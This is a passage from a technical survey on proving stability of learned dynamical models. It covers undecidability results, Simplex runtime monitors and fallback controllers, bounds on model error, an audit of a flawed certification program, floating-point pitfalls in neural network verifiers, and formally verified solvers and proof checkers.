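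The state circles the equilibrium, moving away from it at some angles and towards it at others. Its distance r from the equilibrium can grow 34-fold before shrinking, but over each half turn r falls to about 4 per cent of its earlier value. The function r² e^(−5 sin 2θ), where θ is the state's angle, decreases steadily along this path, which proves that the equilibrium is stable.

Liu and Fitzsimmons also proved that this system has no analytic strict Lyapunov function, even close to the equilibrium. A function is analytic if it equals a power series near each point. Tanh networks are analytic, so no tanh network of any size could certify this system right up to its equilibrium. This obstacle should be rare in practice. It arises here because the system's linearisation is zero, whereas a model with a stable linearisation always has a quadratic Lyapunov function near its equilibrium.

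### Hardness results

Some of these failures are not the fault of any particular method. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic systems, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. They start from a logic puzzle with yes/no variables and turn it into a polynomial V of degree four, which is zero away from the origin only where the puzzle has a solution. They then let the state slide downhill on V:

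dx/dt = −∇V(x)

If the puzzle has no solution, V is positive everywhere except the origin, and every trajectory reaches the origin. Each solution adds a line of equilibria, where the state stays put and never reaches the origin. Anyone who could decide stability quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

The question remains hard when restricted to a bounded region. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved the same hardness for deciding whether a ball of radius 1 lies in the region of attraction, and whether that ball is invariant. By contrast, a program can decide in polynomial time whether an equilibrium is exponentially stable, because this depends only on the linearisation. So for many learned models, it is easy to prove that some neighbourhood of the equilibrium is stable but hard to determine its size.

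When neither the region nor the time is bounded, there can be no general algorithm for deciding stability. Vladimir Arnold conjectured in the 1970s that no algorithm could decide stability for polynomial systems. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved the conjecture for stability in the basic sense, where nearby trajectories stay nearby. For each input to a certain computer program, Korda constructs a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program halts on that input, which no algorithm can decide for every input. The result holds with as few as five state variables, and the cases of three and four remain open.

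Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, extended this to convergence from every starting state. Their theorem covers every odd degree from three upwards, given enough variables. An unlimited search will eventually find the certificate that Ahmadi and El Khadir described for any homogeneous system that is globally stable, but no procedure can detect every system that is not.

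Neural networks are not polynomials, but Shevchenko and colleagues also cite an earlier result that applies more directly to networks. Global asymptotic stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise affine maps in three dimensions. An Euler step of a neural ODE with ReLU units is such a map, and a suitable network can reproduce any map of this kind. So no algorithm can decide, for every three-variable ReLU model run with Euler's method, whether all computed trajectories converge.

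These are again worst-case results, and engineers can make a proof more likely by training models that are easy to certify. But the results mean that "unknown" will remain a possible answer however much the tools improve.

### Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A bounded guarantee is enough if the system never operates outside the region. The standard way to ensure this is the Simplex architecture, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes as having three components. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network without any proof, normally runs the system. A simpler fallback controller has a certificate. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, switches to the fallback when an action could lead to unsafe behaviour, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. The safety argument then depends on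 the decision module and the fallback, which does not have to perform as well as the learned controller.

The monitor has to switch before the state reaches the edge, because the fallback's certificate no longer applies beyond it. Suppose the one-neuron model describes a system under its fallback controller, with the certified interval [−1.5, 1.5]. The learned controller can move the state by at most 0.5 per second. The monitor takes a measurement every 0.1 seconds with an error of up to 0.05, and a switch takes 0.2 seconds to complete. The state can therefore travel 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 after the last measurement that looked safe, so the monitor has to switch when the measured value reaches

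1.5 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 1.3

If the learned controller could move the state by 5 per second, the possible travel would be 1.5, and no threshold would be safe. The engineer would have to limit the controller's actions or use a faster monitor.

A fixed threshold is always based on the worst-case speed. The alternative is to compute the reachable set while the system runs, over the short time that a switch takes, and to switch only if this set extends beyond the certified region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this approach and notes that the calculation has to finish in the time available. Because a late result is as bad as a wrong one, the monitor needs a default action for when the calculation does not finish.

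The monitor's proof therefore has to cover the measurement error in every variable the certificate uses, how fast the state can change under any action the learned controller might take, sensible or not, and the total delay. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system, so a proof for one system does not apply to another.

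The fallback needs a proof that it keeps the system within its limits and brings it to a safe condition from every state in which a switch can happen. The proof has to account for the disturbances and actuator limits at that moment, and it has to hold under the fault that triggered the switch. If that fault is a broken sensor, a fallback that relies on the same sensor offers little protection. If the monitor can return control to the learned controller, a proof must also show that repeated switching is safe, because alternating between two controllers that are each stable can make a system unstable.

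If the fallback's certified region is small, the learned controller has little freedom because the monitor will interrupt it often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the region in two stages for mobile robots that follow a path. They first prove that trajectories converge within a small target set. They then use reachability analysis to find further states from which every trajectory enters that set, and add these states to the certified region. While it runs, the robot assembles the region that fits its current situation and can choose between several fallback controllers. In tests with injected faults, the architecture kept the robot safe while a controller trained to imitate examples drove it.

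Where a learned model only makes predictions, the fallback can be as simple as discarding any prediction for a state outside the verified region and running a conventional solver instead. Many fallback controllers for vehicles and robots just stop the machine, but stopping isn't always safe. In a tokamak, the fallback would have to carry out a gentle shutdown, which is the manoeuvre Wang and colleagues built their learned model to plan.

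## From the learned model to the physical system

A runtime monitor can keep a machine inside the verified region, but the certificate for that region is a theorem about the learned model. If the model predicts the wrong rate of change near the edge, the machine can leave the region even though the proof is correct. To extend the claim to the machine, an engineer has to bound the model error, which is the difference between the learned and physical rates of change, and show that the certificate tolerates errors up to that bound.

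### Model error as a disturbance

Let N(x) be the learned rate of change and f(x) the physical one. The physical system then obeys

dx/dt = N(x) + d, with d = f(x) − N(x)

This is the learned model with a disturbance d added. Nobody knows d exactly, but if its size never exceeds some ε in the verified region, every physical trajectory is also a possible trajectory of the disturbed model for as long as it stays in that region. A proof that covers all disturbances up to ε therefore covers the physical system.

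Suppose the learned law is the one-neuron model. Its interval [−1.5, 1.5] remains invariant under a disturbance of up to 0.31, so it is also invariant for the physical system if the model error never exceeds 0.31. A smaller error can still prevent convergence to zero. With a constant error of 0.1, trajectories settle near 0.10. With a constant error of 0.6, every trajectory that starts in the interval grows without limit, although the certificate for the learned law is as correct as it was with the smaller error.

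If the error changes over time, the state may never settle, but the margin still limits where it can go. The learned law pulls the state towards zero at a rate of more than 0.1 whenever the state is between about 0.10 and 1.79 from zero. Trajectories that start in [−1.5, 1.5] therefore still converge to the band within about 0.10 of zero, however the error varies, as long as it never exceeds 0.1 in size.

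With several state variables, a program can build the error into the Lyapunov condition. If ε limits the error in each variable, the condition becomes

∇V · N(x) + ε ‖∇V‖₁ < 0

where ‖∇V‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes of V. For a quadratic V, the first term shrinks with the square of the distance from the equilibrium and the second only in proportion to the distance, so the condition always fails close to the equilibrium. A certificate with a margin can thus prove that the physical system stays in the region and reaches a neighbourhood of the learned equilibrium, but in general it cannot prove convergence to that equilibrium.

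The physical system still converges exactly to the equilibrium if the error shrinks to zero quickly enough there. On [−1.5, 1.5], the one-neuron model moves the state towards zero at a rate of at least 0.206 times its distance from zero. If the error is never more than 0.2 times that distance, the physical system converges to zero from anywhere in the interval. To use this argument, an engineer must know where the physical equilibrium is. That is easy for a pendulum, which hangs straight down at rest, but harder for a chemical reactor.

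### Error bounds against known equations

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) computes a guaranteed ε for networks that imitate known equations. Its program divides the region into boxes and replaces f in each box with its linear approximation at the centre, plus an interval that bounds the remainder. The network verifier Marabou then searches each box for a state where the network could differ from f by more than ε. If there is none, the bound holds throughout the box. If Marabou finds a candidate, the program compares the network with the true f at that state. If they differ by more than ε, the program reports a violation. Otherwise, it splits the box and tries again.

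The table gives results for some of the networks with three layers of 64 neurons. The last column is the time taken by dReal, the solver earlier work used for the same task.

| System | Inputs | Region | Error bound ε | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 0.007 | 0.6 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | ±1 in each | 0.012 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | ±3 in each | 0.25 | 49 s | over 1 hour |
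| Steam governor | 3 | ±1 in each | 0.06 | 69 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | not given | not given | 95 s | over 1 hour |

Mathiesen and colleagues certified the whole region for all ten networks of this size, while dReal timed out on eight. The jet-engine bound is tight relative to the rates of change, which reach 4 in that region. The spacecraft result is harder to judge without its error bound. The spacecraft model's seven inputs are five state variables and two control actions.

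A low average error cannot replace this check. In another experiment, a network predicted 50 future states of a two-variable system from its starting state. Its mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002, but the program found 29 violations of the permitted error of 0.1. All came from two starting states near a corner of the region, where training data are often sparse. The program certified 99.03 per cent of the region in under three minutes.

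The method needs the true equations, or guaranteed linear bounds on them in every box. It therefore suits a network that replaces a slow but trusted simulator. The residual bounds for PINNs have the same limitation, because they measure the network against a stated equation. Mathiesen and colleagues also compressed a network with 4.2 million parameters, trained on the Lorenz system, into one with 67,000. Checking that the two stayed within 0.6 of each other took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. The larger network served as the reference, so the check does not show how far either network is from the Lorenz equations.

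### What has to replace the equations

Many physical systems are known only through measurements, and no finite number of measurements can bound the model error on its own. Suppose an engineer measures the one-neuron system's rate of change exactly at 31 states, spaced 0.1 apart from −1.5 to 1.5. The rate is about −0.52 at x = 1.0 and −0.50 at x = 1.1. Another law could match all 31 readings but rise above zero between these two states, and a trajectory starting at 1.5 would then get stuck near 1.1. More readings would make the gaps where this can happen smaller, but some gaps would always remain.

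The usual remedy is to assume a Lipschitz bound L on the rate of change, like the one in the PINN error bounds. The hidden rise between 1.0 and 1.1 requires L greater than 10, while the true value for this system is 1. If the engineer can justify L = 1, the 31 readings are enough to prove that every trajectory from [−1.5, 1.5] comes within 0.1 of zero and stays there. With a more cautious L = 5, they are enough to prove this only for a distance of 0.3. With L = 10, they are not enough to prove that a trajectory starting at 1.5 gets anywhere near zero.

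Proving invariance again requires less information. The interval has only two boundary points, so if the law is continuous and depends only on x, the engineer can prove invariance from an exact reading at each point, without L. With two or more state variables, the boundary contains infinitely many states, so the engineer needs L to prove invariance as well.

*Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction* (Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. At each state, the measurements and the Lipschitz bound confine the rate of change to a box of possible values. The algorithm searches for a Lyapunov function, made of flat triangular pieces, that decreases for every rate in the box. Where the box contains zero, the state could be an equilibrium, so the algorithm takes a new measurement there. For a heavily damped pendulum, it needed 147 measurements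 and 472 seconds to find a region covering about half of the true region of attraction. For a reversed Van der Pol oscillator, it needed 370 measurements and covered 46 per cent of the true region.

These regions are not quite proven. The algorithm checks the decrease condition only at the corners of each triangle, which is enough if the bounds on the rate of change are linear across the triangle. Khattabi and colleagues relax that requirement in their numerical examples, so the condition could fail inside a triangle.

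The number of measurements needed grows quickly with the number of variables. To guarantee an error of 0.012 with L = 3, measurements on a regular grid must be at most 0.008 apart. Covering −1 to 1 in each variable then takes 62,500 measurements for two variables and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for six. An earlier method used nine million evenly spaced samples to prove the stability of the two-variable Van der Pol oscillator. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, sample densely only where the decrease of V is hard to prove. They needed a few thousand samples for systems with two or three variables, and in the best case less than 0.01 per cent as many as the earlier method. A physical experiment would still have to place the system in each requested state, which may be slow or dangerous.

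The proof is valid only if L is not too low. Physics can sometimes supply a safe value. For a pendulum, the length of the rod, gravity and friction limit how quickly the acceleration can vary. Data alone cannot guarantee a safe value, because the steepest change between measured states is only a lower bound on the true maximum. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) proves that its estimate of L converges to the true value as the amount of data grows without limit, but a finite data set gives only a confidence bound. An L that is too low sometimes contradicts the readings. For example, L = 0.5 would make the readings at 0 and 0.1 impossible. But an L that fits all the readings may still be too low, because the steepest part may lie between the measured states. The observed error bound in the surgical safety filter may be too low for the same reason.

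Real measurements contain noise, so the engineer also has to assume a limit on its size. If each of the 31 readings could be wrong by up to 0.1, then even with L = 1 they would prove only that trajectories come within 0.2 of zero. Sensors also often record states rather than rates of change. Estimating a rate from successive states adds error, which the engineer can bound only by assuming a limit on how fast the rate itself changes.

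Some properties of a system cannot be recovered reliably even with unlimited data. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) study the Koopman operator, which describes how any measured quantity changes from one time step to the next. Its spectrum contains the system's frequencies and its rates of growth and decay. They construct adversarial systems by altering a system's behaviour in ways that remain consistent with the data. They use these to prove that, for some classes of system, no sequence of ever better algorithms can recover the spectrum with a success rate above 50 per cent. They also give algorithms with guaranteed error bounds for systems that meet extra conditions, which they say are common in physics. An engineer who wants to use these guarantees has to justify assuming that the system meets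 those conditions.

### Statistical certificates

Another way to reduce the burden of proof is to accept a stated probability of error. *SCORE*, the sampling method that handled 500 variables, does this, but it needs the equations of motion because it computes dV/dt and its slopes directly. Its nominal confidence of 99.99 per cent therefore applies to the search and does not cover differences between the model and the physical system. Using the method on a learned model would require adding the ε term to the Lyapunov condition and justifying the value of ε.

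The conditions behind that confidence are also hard to check. The random search must have run long enough to reach its long-run distribution, and the maximum of dV/dt must be an isolated peak, not a plateau. *SCORE* applies a goodness-of-fit test to the highest values it finds, but passing the test does not prove that the search explored the whole region. The paper therefore calls the result a conditional certificate.

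In a test on the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, the sum-of-squares method certified 95 per cent of the true region of attraction. *SCORE* certified 83 per cent with the same polynomial Lyapunov function and 37 per cent with its own simpler function. The system with 500 variables was linear, and the eigenvalues of a single matrix determine whether a linear system is stable. That test therefore shows that the sampling scales, but it is weak evidence that the method works on large nonlinear models.

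When the disturbance is random, an engineer can replace the worst-case bound with a noise model. For their probabilistic guarantee, Su and colleagues assume that the noise strength is known at every state and falls to zero at the equilibrium. Convergence requires the second assumption because noise of constant strength would keep the one-neuron system moving around zero and eventually push the state out of [−1.5, 1.5]. For systems with persistent noise, it is more realistic to claim that the state stays in the region for a given time with a given probability.

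### Attractors missing from the data

Model error can be largest where there are no measurements. A ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys has two attractors, one at the bottom of each valley, and even all the trajectories that end in the left valley may contain no information about the right one. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* using the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like this. They trained three leading kinds of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one valley. The models reproduced that valley but not the other. More data from the first valley did not help, whereas the same kinds of model learned both valleys when the training data included both.

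Göring and colleagues prove that if the class of models is flexible enough, infinitely many of them match the system perfectly in the observed valley but have a substantial error elsewhere. Training also seems to favour these models. When the team further trained networks that already reproduced both valleys, using data from only one, the error in the other valley grew about 20-fold, while the error in the valley used for training hardly changed.

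A certificate cannot detect that a model is missing one of the physical system's attractors. If the model has only one attractor, a program might correctly prove that every trajectory in the model converges to it, although a strong enough push would send the physical system to another. The usual kind of model that is stable by construction would always miss the other attractor, because it can have only one.

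Prior knowledge can solve the problem. Göring and colleagues also prove that if the true law is a combination of terms from a known list, a single trajectory is usually enough to identify the law everywhere, including in valleys the trajectory never visits. The exceptions are trajectories that satisfy an algebraic equation, such as some perfectly regular cycles. With the right list, a standard regression method called SINDy recovered the whole Duffing landscape from data in one valley. When the team removed the cubic term from the list, the result was correct at best locally. The method depends on knowing the form of the law, a much stronger assumption than a Lipschitz bound.

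A system can also acquire new behaviour when its conditions change. The one-neuron system does so at a tipping point, where the constant push d is about 0.53. If a model is trained only on data with smaller pushes, those data contain no examples of what happens past that point. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, call prediction in unobserved regimes "essentially unresolved". They study models that learn a whole family of systems at once and represent each system by a few numbers, which often track physical parameters such as d.

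Learned models can fail because a physical parameter usually affects only one or two terms of the law, but in a network it can affect all of them. Training data do not determine these extra effects, and the resulting errors can grow in proportion to the distance from the training range, until the model predicts a tipping point that does not exist. Models can also fail because the same learned number controls both the location and stability of the equilibria, although physical parameters often change one without the other. Trede and colleagues penalise the extra effects and control location and stability separately. In their experiments, these changes let models predict behaviour beyond tipping points without data from the new regime.

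They also derive a formula for how far a model can extrapolate reliably. It addresses a third source of error, which arises when a model learns discrete time steps instead of a continuous law. The theory assumes that the parameter enters the law linearly, possibly after a change of variable. This assumption holds for many textbook systems, but an engineer would have to justify it for a real machine.

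### Proving that a learned cycle exists in the true equations

The opposite question is whether a cycle found in a learned model also exists in the true system. *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (Loh and Mireles James, 2026) answers it for two systems with known equations. The authors fit a polynomial differential equation to simulated data, look for a cycle in the fitted model and keep it fixed as a candidate. They then check the candidate against the original equations, using the contraction test from the section on interval arithmetic. If the test succeeds, it proves that the original equations have a cycle within a stated distance of the candidate.

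The first system is the Mackey–Glass equation, a model of physiological control in which the rate of change depends on the value 17 time units earlier:

dx/dt = 0.2 x(t − 17) / (1 + x(t − 17)¹⁰) − 0.1 x(t)

Its state is a whole stretch of history, so no finite list of numbers describes it completely. Loh and Mireles James used six equally spaced readings of one recorded quantity as the state and fitted polynomials to them. They proved that a true cycle lies within 0.0006 of the candidate, in a measure that combines the frequency with the shape of the wave. The candidate's period is 46.731, and the true period lies between 46.710 and 46.752. After they refined the candidate with the true equation, a second proof reduced the bound on the original candidate's error to 0.00042, so the first bound was already fairly tight.

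The second system is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time. The candidate lies within 0.00001 of a true cycle, again without any correction from the true equation. This is a weaker test of learning, because the training data contained exact rates of change from a truncated version of the equation, and that version is itself a polynomial of the kind the regression fits. The regression recovered it almost perfectly, so the proof mostly measures the effect of the truncation.

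A more realistic experiment used time series from sensors at fixed positions. The candidates improved as the number of sensors rose, and they converged to true cycles after a few corrections with the true equation. But with more than about 24 sensors, the fitted models became unstable because the data no longer determined how strongly the finest ripples are damped. Loh and Mireles James certified one of these cycles after correction, but did not certify any uncorrected candidates.

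They state that a successful test does not show that the cycle is stable or that the model and the true system behave alike elsewhere, and that a failed test is inconclusive because the bounds may be too loose. The Mackey–Glass candidate is also not an exact cycle of the fitted model, because the team constrained its six components to be delayed copies of one signal, and the components of a model cycle need not be.

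The certified cycle comes from a Mackey–Glass model that is a poor simulator. When Loh and Mireles James ran the model freely, its state left the permitted range after 58 time units from one starting state and after less than 3 from another. One turn of the cycle takes about 47 time units. A lower-degree polynomial model completed all 12 of its forecasts over 150 time units.

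## When the checking itself goes wrong

Every certificate depends on a program that multiplies intervals, splits boxes or compares sets. An error in that program can make it report a false claim as proved. Rychlik's March 2026 paper on the false cycle includes its full program, so anyone can audit it. The audit below, which is not in the paper, shows that the program's main result is false.

### An audit of Rychlik's program

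According to the paper's theorem, every state that starts in the box where both components lie between 0.78 and 1.22 is within 0.1 of the false cycle in both components after seven steps. The paper adds that this neighbourhood is invariant and that the cycle attracts the whole box.

The x₁ coordinate alone is enough to disprove the seven-step claim. Every state on the cycle has x₁ = 0, and one Heun step multiplies a positive x₁ by at least 0.82 − 0.072x₁. Every state in the box starts with x₁ at 0.78 or more, so after seven steps x₁ is still above 0.14 and no state from the box is within 0.1 of the cycle.

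The program misses this because its test for capture is much looser than the theorem. Besides checking only the midpoint of a piece's x₂ range, it checks only the lower end of the x₁ range, and it accepts the piece if both are within 1.3 of a cycle state. The neighbourhood of radius 1.3 is not invariant. Three examples on the x₂-axis, where the solver map is g, show what the neighbourhood contains:

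- The false constant value at 6.18 is only 0.79 from the cycle state at 6.97, but a state placed there stays there and never joins the cycle.
- The state 8.31177 is 1.10 from the cycle state at 7.215, but g maps it to the origin (to the precision given).
- States between 8.312 and 8.51 land below zero. Since g(x)/x is positive for every negative x, they never return to the cycle, whose states are all positive.

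The program's other shortcut, setting x₁ to zero near the x₂-axis, loses states. For example, if the program set x₁ to zero for a piece with x₁ between 0.01 and 0.05, it would stop following the states in that piece.

Rychlik's conclusion about the starting point (1, 1) is probably still true. In an ordinary run from that point, x₂ enters the interval J = [4.5, 4.8] after 22 steps and settles onto the cycle. The valid proof on the axis showed that the cycle captures J.

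The claim about the whole box is false. Runs from (1, 1) and from the box's edge at (1.22, 1) both settle onto the cycle, but with different timing. After 11 steps, the first is at x₂ = 7.18 and the second is at x₂ = 4.66. If every start on the line between these two points settled onto the cycle, each would have one of four possible timings, and a small enough change to the start would leave its timing the same. The timing would then be the same all along the line, but it differs at the two ends, so at least one start in between never settles onto the cycle. The two runs used ordinary arithmetic, but their rounding errors are far too small to explain the difference in timing.

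The exceptional starts probably form thin curves, so random test runs would almost never find one. This is the kind of gap that a proof should reveal, and the loose capture test hid it. A sound program would have to do three things differently:

1. Prove that the cycle captures some region around it, including a range of positive x₁.
2. Count a piece as captured only if the whole piece lies inside that region.
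3. Near the axis, stretch a piece until it includes the axis, instead of moving it there.

Such a program could probably certify a small box around (1, 1), but it would never finish on the original box because it could not decide the pieces containing the exceptional starting points.

### Rounding errors in verifiers

Rychlik's program does its arithmetic carefully, but its logic is faulty. Many neural network verifiers have sound logic but unsound arithmetic, because they compute with ordinary floating-point numbers and do not bound the rounding errors.

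Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can produce false proofs. They tested a complete verifier, which is designed to end with either a proof or a counterexample, and found images for which it wrongly reported that no small change would alter the label. They also constructed a network for which CROWN, a verifier that uses looser bounds, gave a false proof. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* likewise shows that someone can design a network whose actual robustness differs from the verifier's result.

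Huang and colleagues used CROWN to prove that their Segway controller keeps its set invariant. The attack on CROWN does not make that proof wrong, because nobody designed the controller to deceive the verifier. But unless the program bounds its rounding errors, the proof assumes, without checking, that those errors are smaller than the proof's margins. An engineer who receives a trained model from an outside supplier has more reason to worry, because the supplier could have designed the model to deceive the verifier.

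### The verified model and the deployed model

Even a verifier that computes exactly can certify a different computation from the one the machine runs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied such a certifier, which comes with a formal proof of correctness. It certifies an image if no permitted change to the image could eliminate the winning label's lead. The proof assumes that the network also computes exactly, but the deployed networks used single precision, which stores about seven significant digits.

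For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found no false certificates among the test images when the permitted changes to the image were of the usual sizes. False certificates appeared only for specially constructed images and for changes of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights of the handwritten-digit network to make its rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found a permitted change that altered the label. In a similar test on small colour photographs, 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false. Both figures are minimums because the search can miss cases. The exact certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones because it does not check their rounding errors.

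Rounding at every step can give a learned dynamical model a false equilibrium. Suppose a battery monitor stores the temperature in single precision and updates it every millisecond. The battery is at 40 °C and warming by 0.001 °C per second, so each update should add 0.000001 °C. Near 40, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.000004 apart, so the sum rounds back to 40. The battery would reach 60 °C in less than six hours while the monitor still showed 40 °C. A proof about the exact solver map would not reveal this problem, although double precision would remove it.

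The order of operations can also change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Software libraries and graphics processors add the terms of a network in different orders, and Jia and Rinard measured different outputs from several implementations of the same network. An engineer who moves a certified model from a workstation to an embedded controller may therefore change the function it computes.

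Murray's remedy keeps the exact analysis and adds a bound on how much rounding can change the outputs for any permitted input. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It takes milliseconds per image, and on most models it certified only slightly fewer images. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, but the certifier itself is a separate Python program without a formal proof. The theory covers only activation functions that computers evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU. It excludes tanh, which the one-neuron model and many other neural ODEs use.

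### Proofs of the wrong claim

Converting a model for the verifier can introduce larger errors than rounding does. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers usually export a trained network to a file format that the verifier can read. Some exporters record only the operations from one example run, so they lose any branch that the run did not take. Others may handle array layouts or preprocessing differently from the original program. The verifier can then produce a correct certificate for a network that differs from the one engineers intend to use.

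Input scaling is an obvious risk for a dynamical model. Training often divides each variable by its typical size. If the exported file leaves out that division, the verifier would treat a region specified in degrees Celsius as one in scaled units, without detecting the error.

George and colleagues propose defining the network once, in the proof assistant Lean, and using that definition to run, train and verify it. Outside programs may propose bounds, but Lean checks them against this definition. The proof does not cover fast code for graphics processors, which the framework marks as an explicit assumption so reviewers can see what remains unverified.

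### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Verifiers are large programs built for speed, and proving one correct is usually impractical. Instead, the verifier can output a proof of each result for a much smaller program to check, so that only the smaller program has to be correct.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, built such a checker for Marabou, the verifier that Mathiesen and colleagues used to bound model error. Their toy network illustrates the method. Its output y is twice one neuron's value a, minus another's value b, so

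2a − b − y = 0

Suppose the claim is that y never reaches 4. Marabou adds the opposite, y ≥ 4, as a constraint and checks for a contradiction. Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, the left-hand side is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2 and cannot equal zero.

In a larger network, the proof includes a multiplier for each equation, chosen so that the weighted sum of the equations cannot hold within the known bounds. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the equations and bounds have no common solution. Finding them may take a long search, but the checker only has to multiply and add. Marabou also splits the problem into cases according to whether a ReLU unit is on or off, and the proof must include a contradiction for each case.

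A checker can have faults too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and computes in floating point, like the verifiers whose errors it is meant to catch. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved the core step correct. Showing that the whole checker is correct requires proving several properties, such as that the cases cover every possibility, and they proved only some of these. Their version is slower than the original.

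The proofs also take up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations to produce them, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to shorten the proofs, which adds 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a large network with an unchecked result and a smaller one with a checked result.

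For differential equations, Qian and Platzer's proof checker, which rejected JuliaReach's calculations on the enzyme model, plays the same role.

### A formally verified ODE solver

The most thorough remedy is to prove that the solver is correct. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) does this in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL for the calculations behind Tucker's proof that the Lorenz attractor exists. Tucker had already found and fixed some bugs in his C++ program.

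Tucker's proof follows trajectories from a flat surface until they cross it again. Immler used Tucker's output to divide the relevant part of the surface into 400 sets of starting states. The verified solver enclosed all trajectories from each set, using zonotopes to limit the wrapping effect. It checked that the trajectories returned to the permitted part of the surface, and that small differences between them grew as the proof of chaos requires.

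| | Tucker's program | Immler's verified solver |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 30 hours | 132 hours |
| Code | about 12,700 lines, including the interval library | 13,200 lines, generated from the formal definitions |
| Definitions and proofs checked by computer | none | about 45,000 lines |

The two programs ran on different machines and use different algorithms, so the times are only a rough comparison. A slowdown of four to five times would be acceptable for most certificates. Writing the proofs is the greater burden, but less than a tenth of that work was specific to the Lorenz equations. Someone could reuse the rest for a different equation, in principle including a neural ODE, although a trained network is a far longer formula than the three Lorenz equations.

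Immler's result still assumes bounds for a small cube around the origin that Tucker derived on paper and nobody has checked in Isabelle. Tucker handled the cube separately because some trajectories take infinitely long to reach the equilibrium at the origin, so no solver can follow them to the end. A reader also has to trust Isabelle's translation of the verified algorithm into executable code, and the compiler.

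### Proof assistants in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers supply some of the pieces that a fully checked certificate would need. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) proves a general Lyapunov theorem for systems that change continuously, in steps or in both ways, so the theorem applies to both the flow and the solver map. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026) provides a framework for the kind of contraction test used to locate equilibria and cycles. *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) proves in Isabelle that the solutions of a standard epidemic model exist for all time.

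Floating-point arithmetic has been harder to include. *DSLean* (2026) translates proofs of interval bounds from the solver Gappa into Lean. Gappa is best known for handling floating point, but in February *DSLean* used only Gappa's exact arithmetic because Lean still lacked the necessary results. By September, *FloatLib* (2026) offered verified floating-point arithmetic in Lean.

*Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster, 2025) shows how much work it can take to verify a numerical method. Verifying bisection, which finds a zero by repeatedly halving an interval, took 195 lines. Verifying fixed-point iteration, which applies a function repeatedly until the result settles, took 1,111 lines, plus 4,754 lines of supporting mathematics that others can reuse. Both proofs assume arbitrary precision, so they do not cover the rounding in a deployed program.

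Automation may reduce this effort. Murray used generative AI to develop both the Rocq proofs and the Python certifier. Rocq checks every step of the proofs, so Murray had to audit only the definitions, assumptions and main theorems. The Python program has no such check. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model similarly proposes certificates, and automatic solvers and Lean check them.

A proof assistant checks only whether a proof establishes the theorem as written. It would have rejected any proof of Rychlik's seven-step claim, which is false. But it would accept a correct proof based on TNODEV's formal definition of safety, even though that definition ignores violations before the final time.

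## How certificates fit into safety certification

In safety certification, an authority decides whether a whole machine, such as an aircraft, is safe enough to operate under stated conditions. A stability certificate proves a property of one model inside the machine. An applicant who wants to rely on the certificate must explain how that property supports a claim about the machine, and reviewers must be able to check the explanation. Aviation has the most developed guidance on doing this for learned models, although much of it is not yet binding.

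### What an aviation authority asks for

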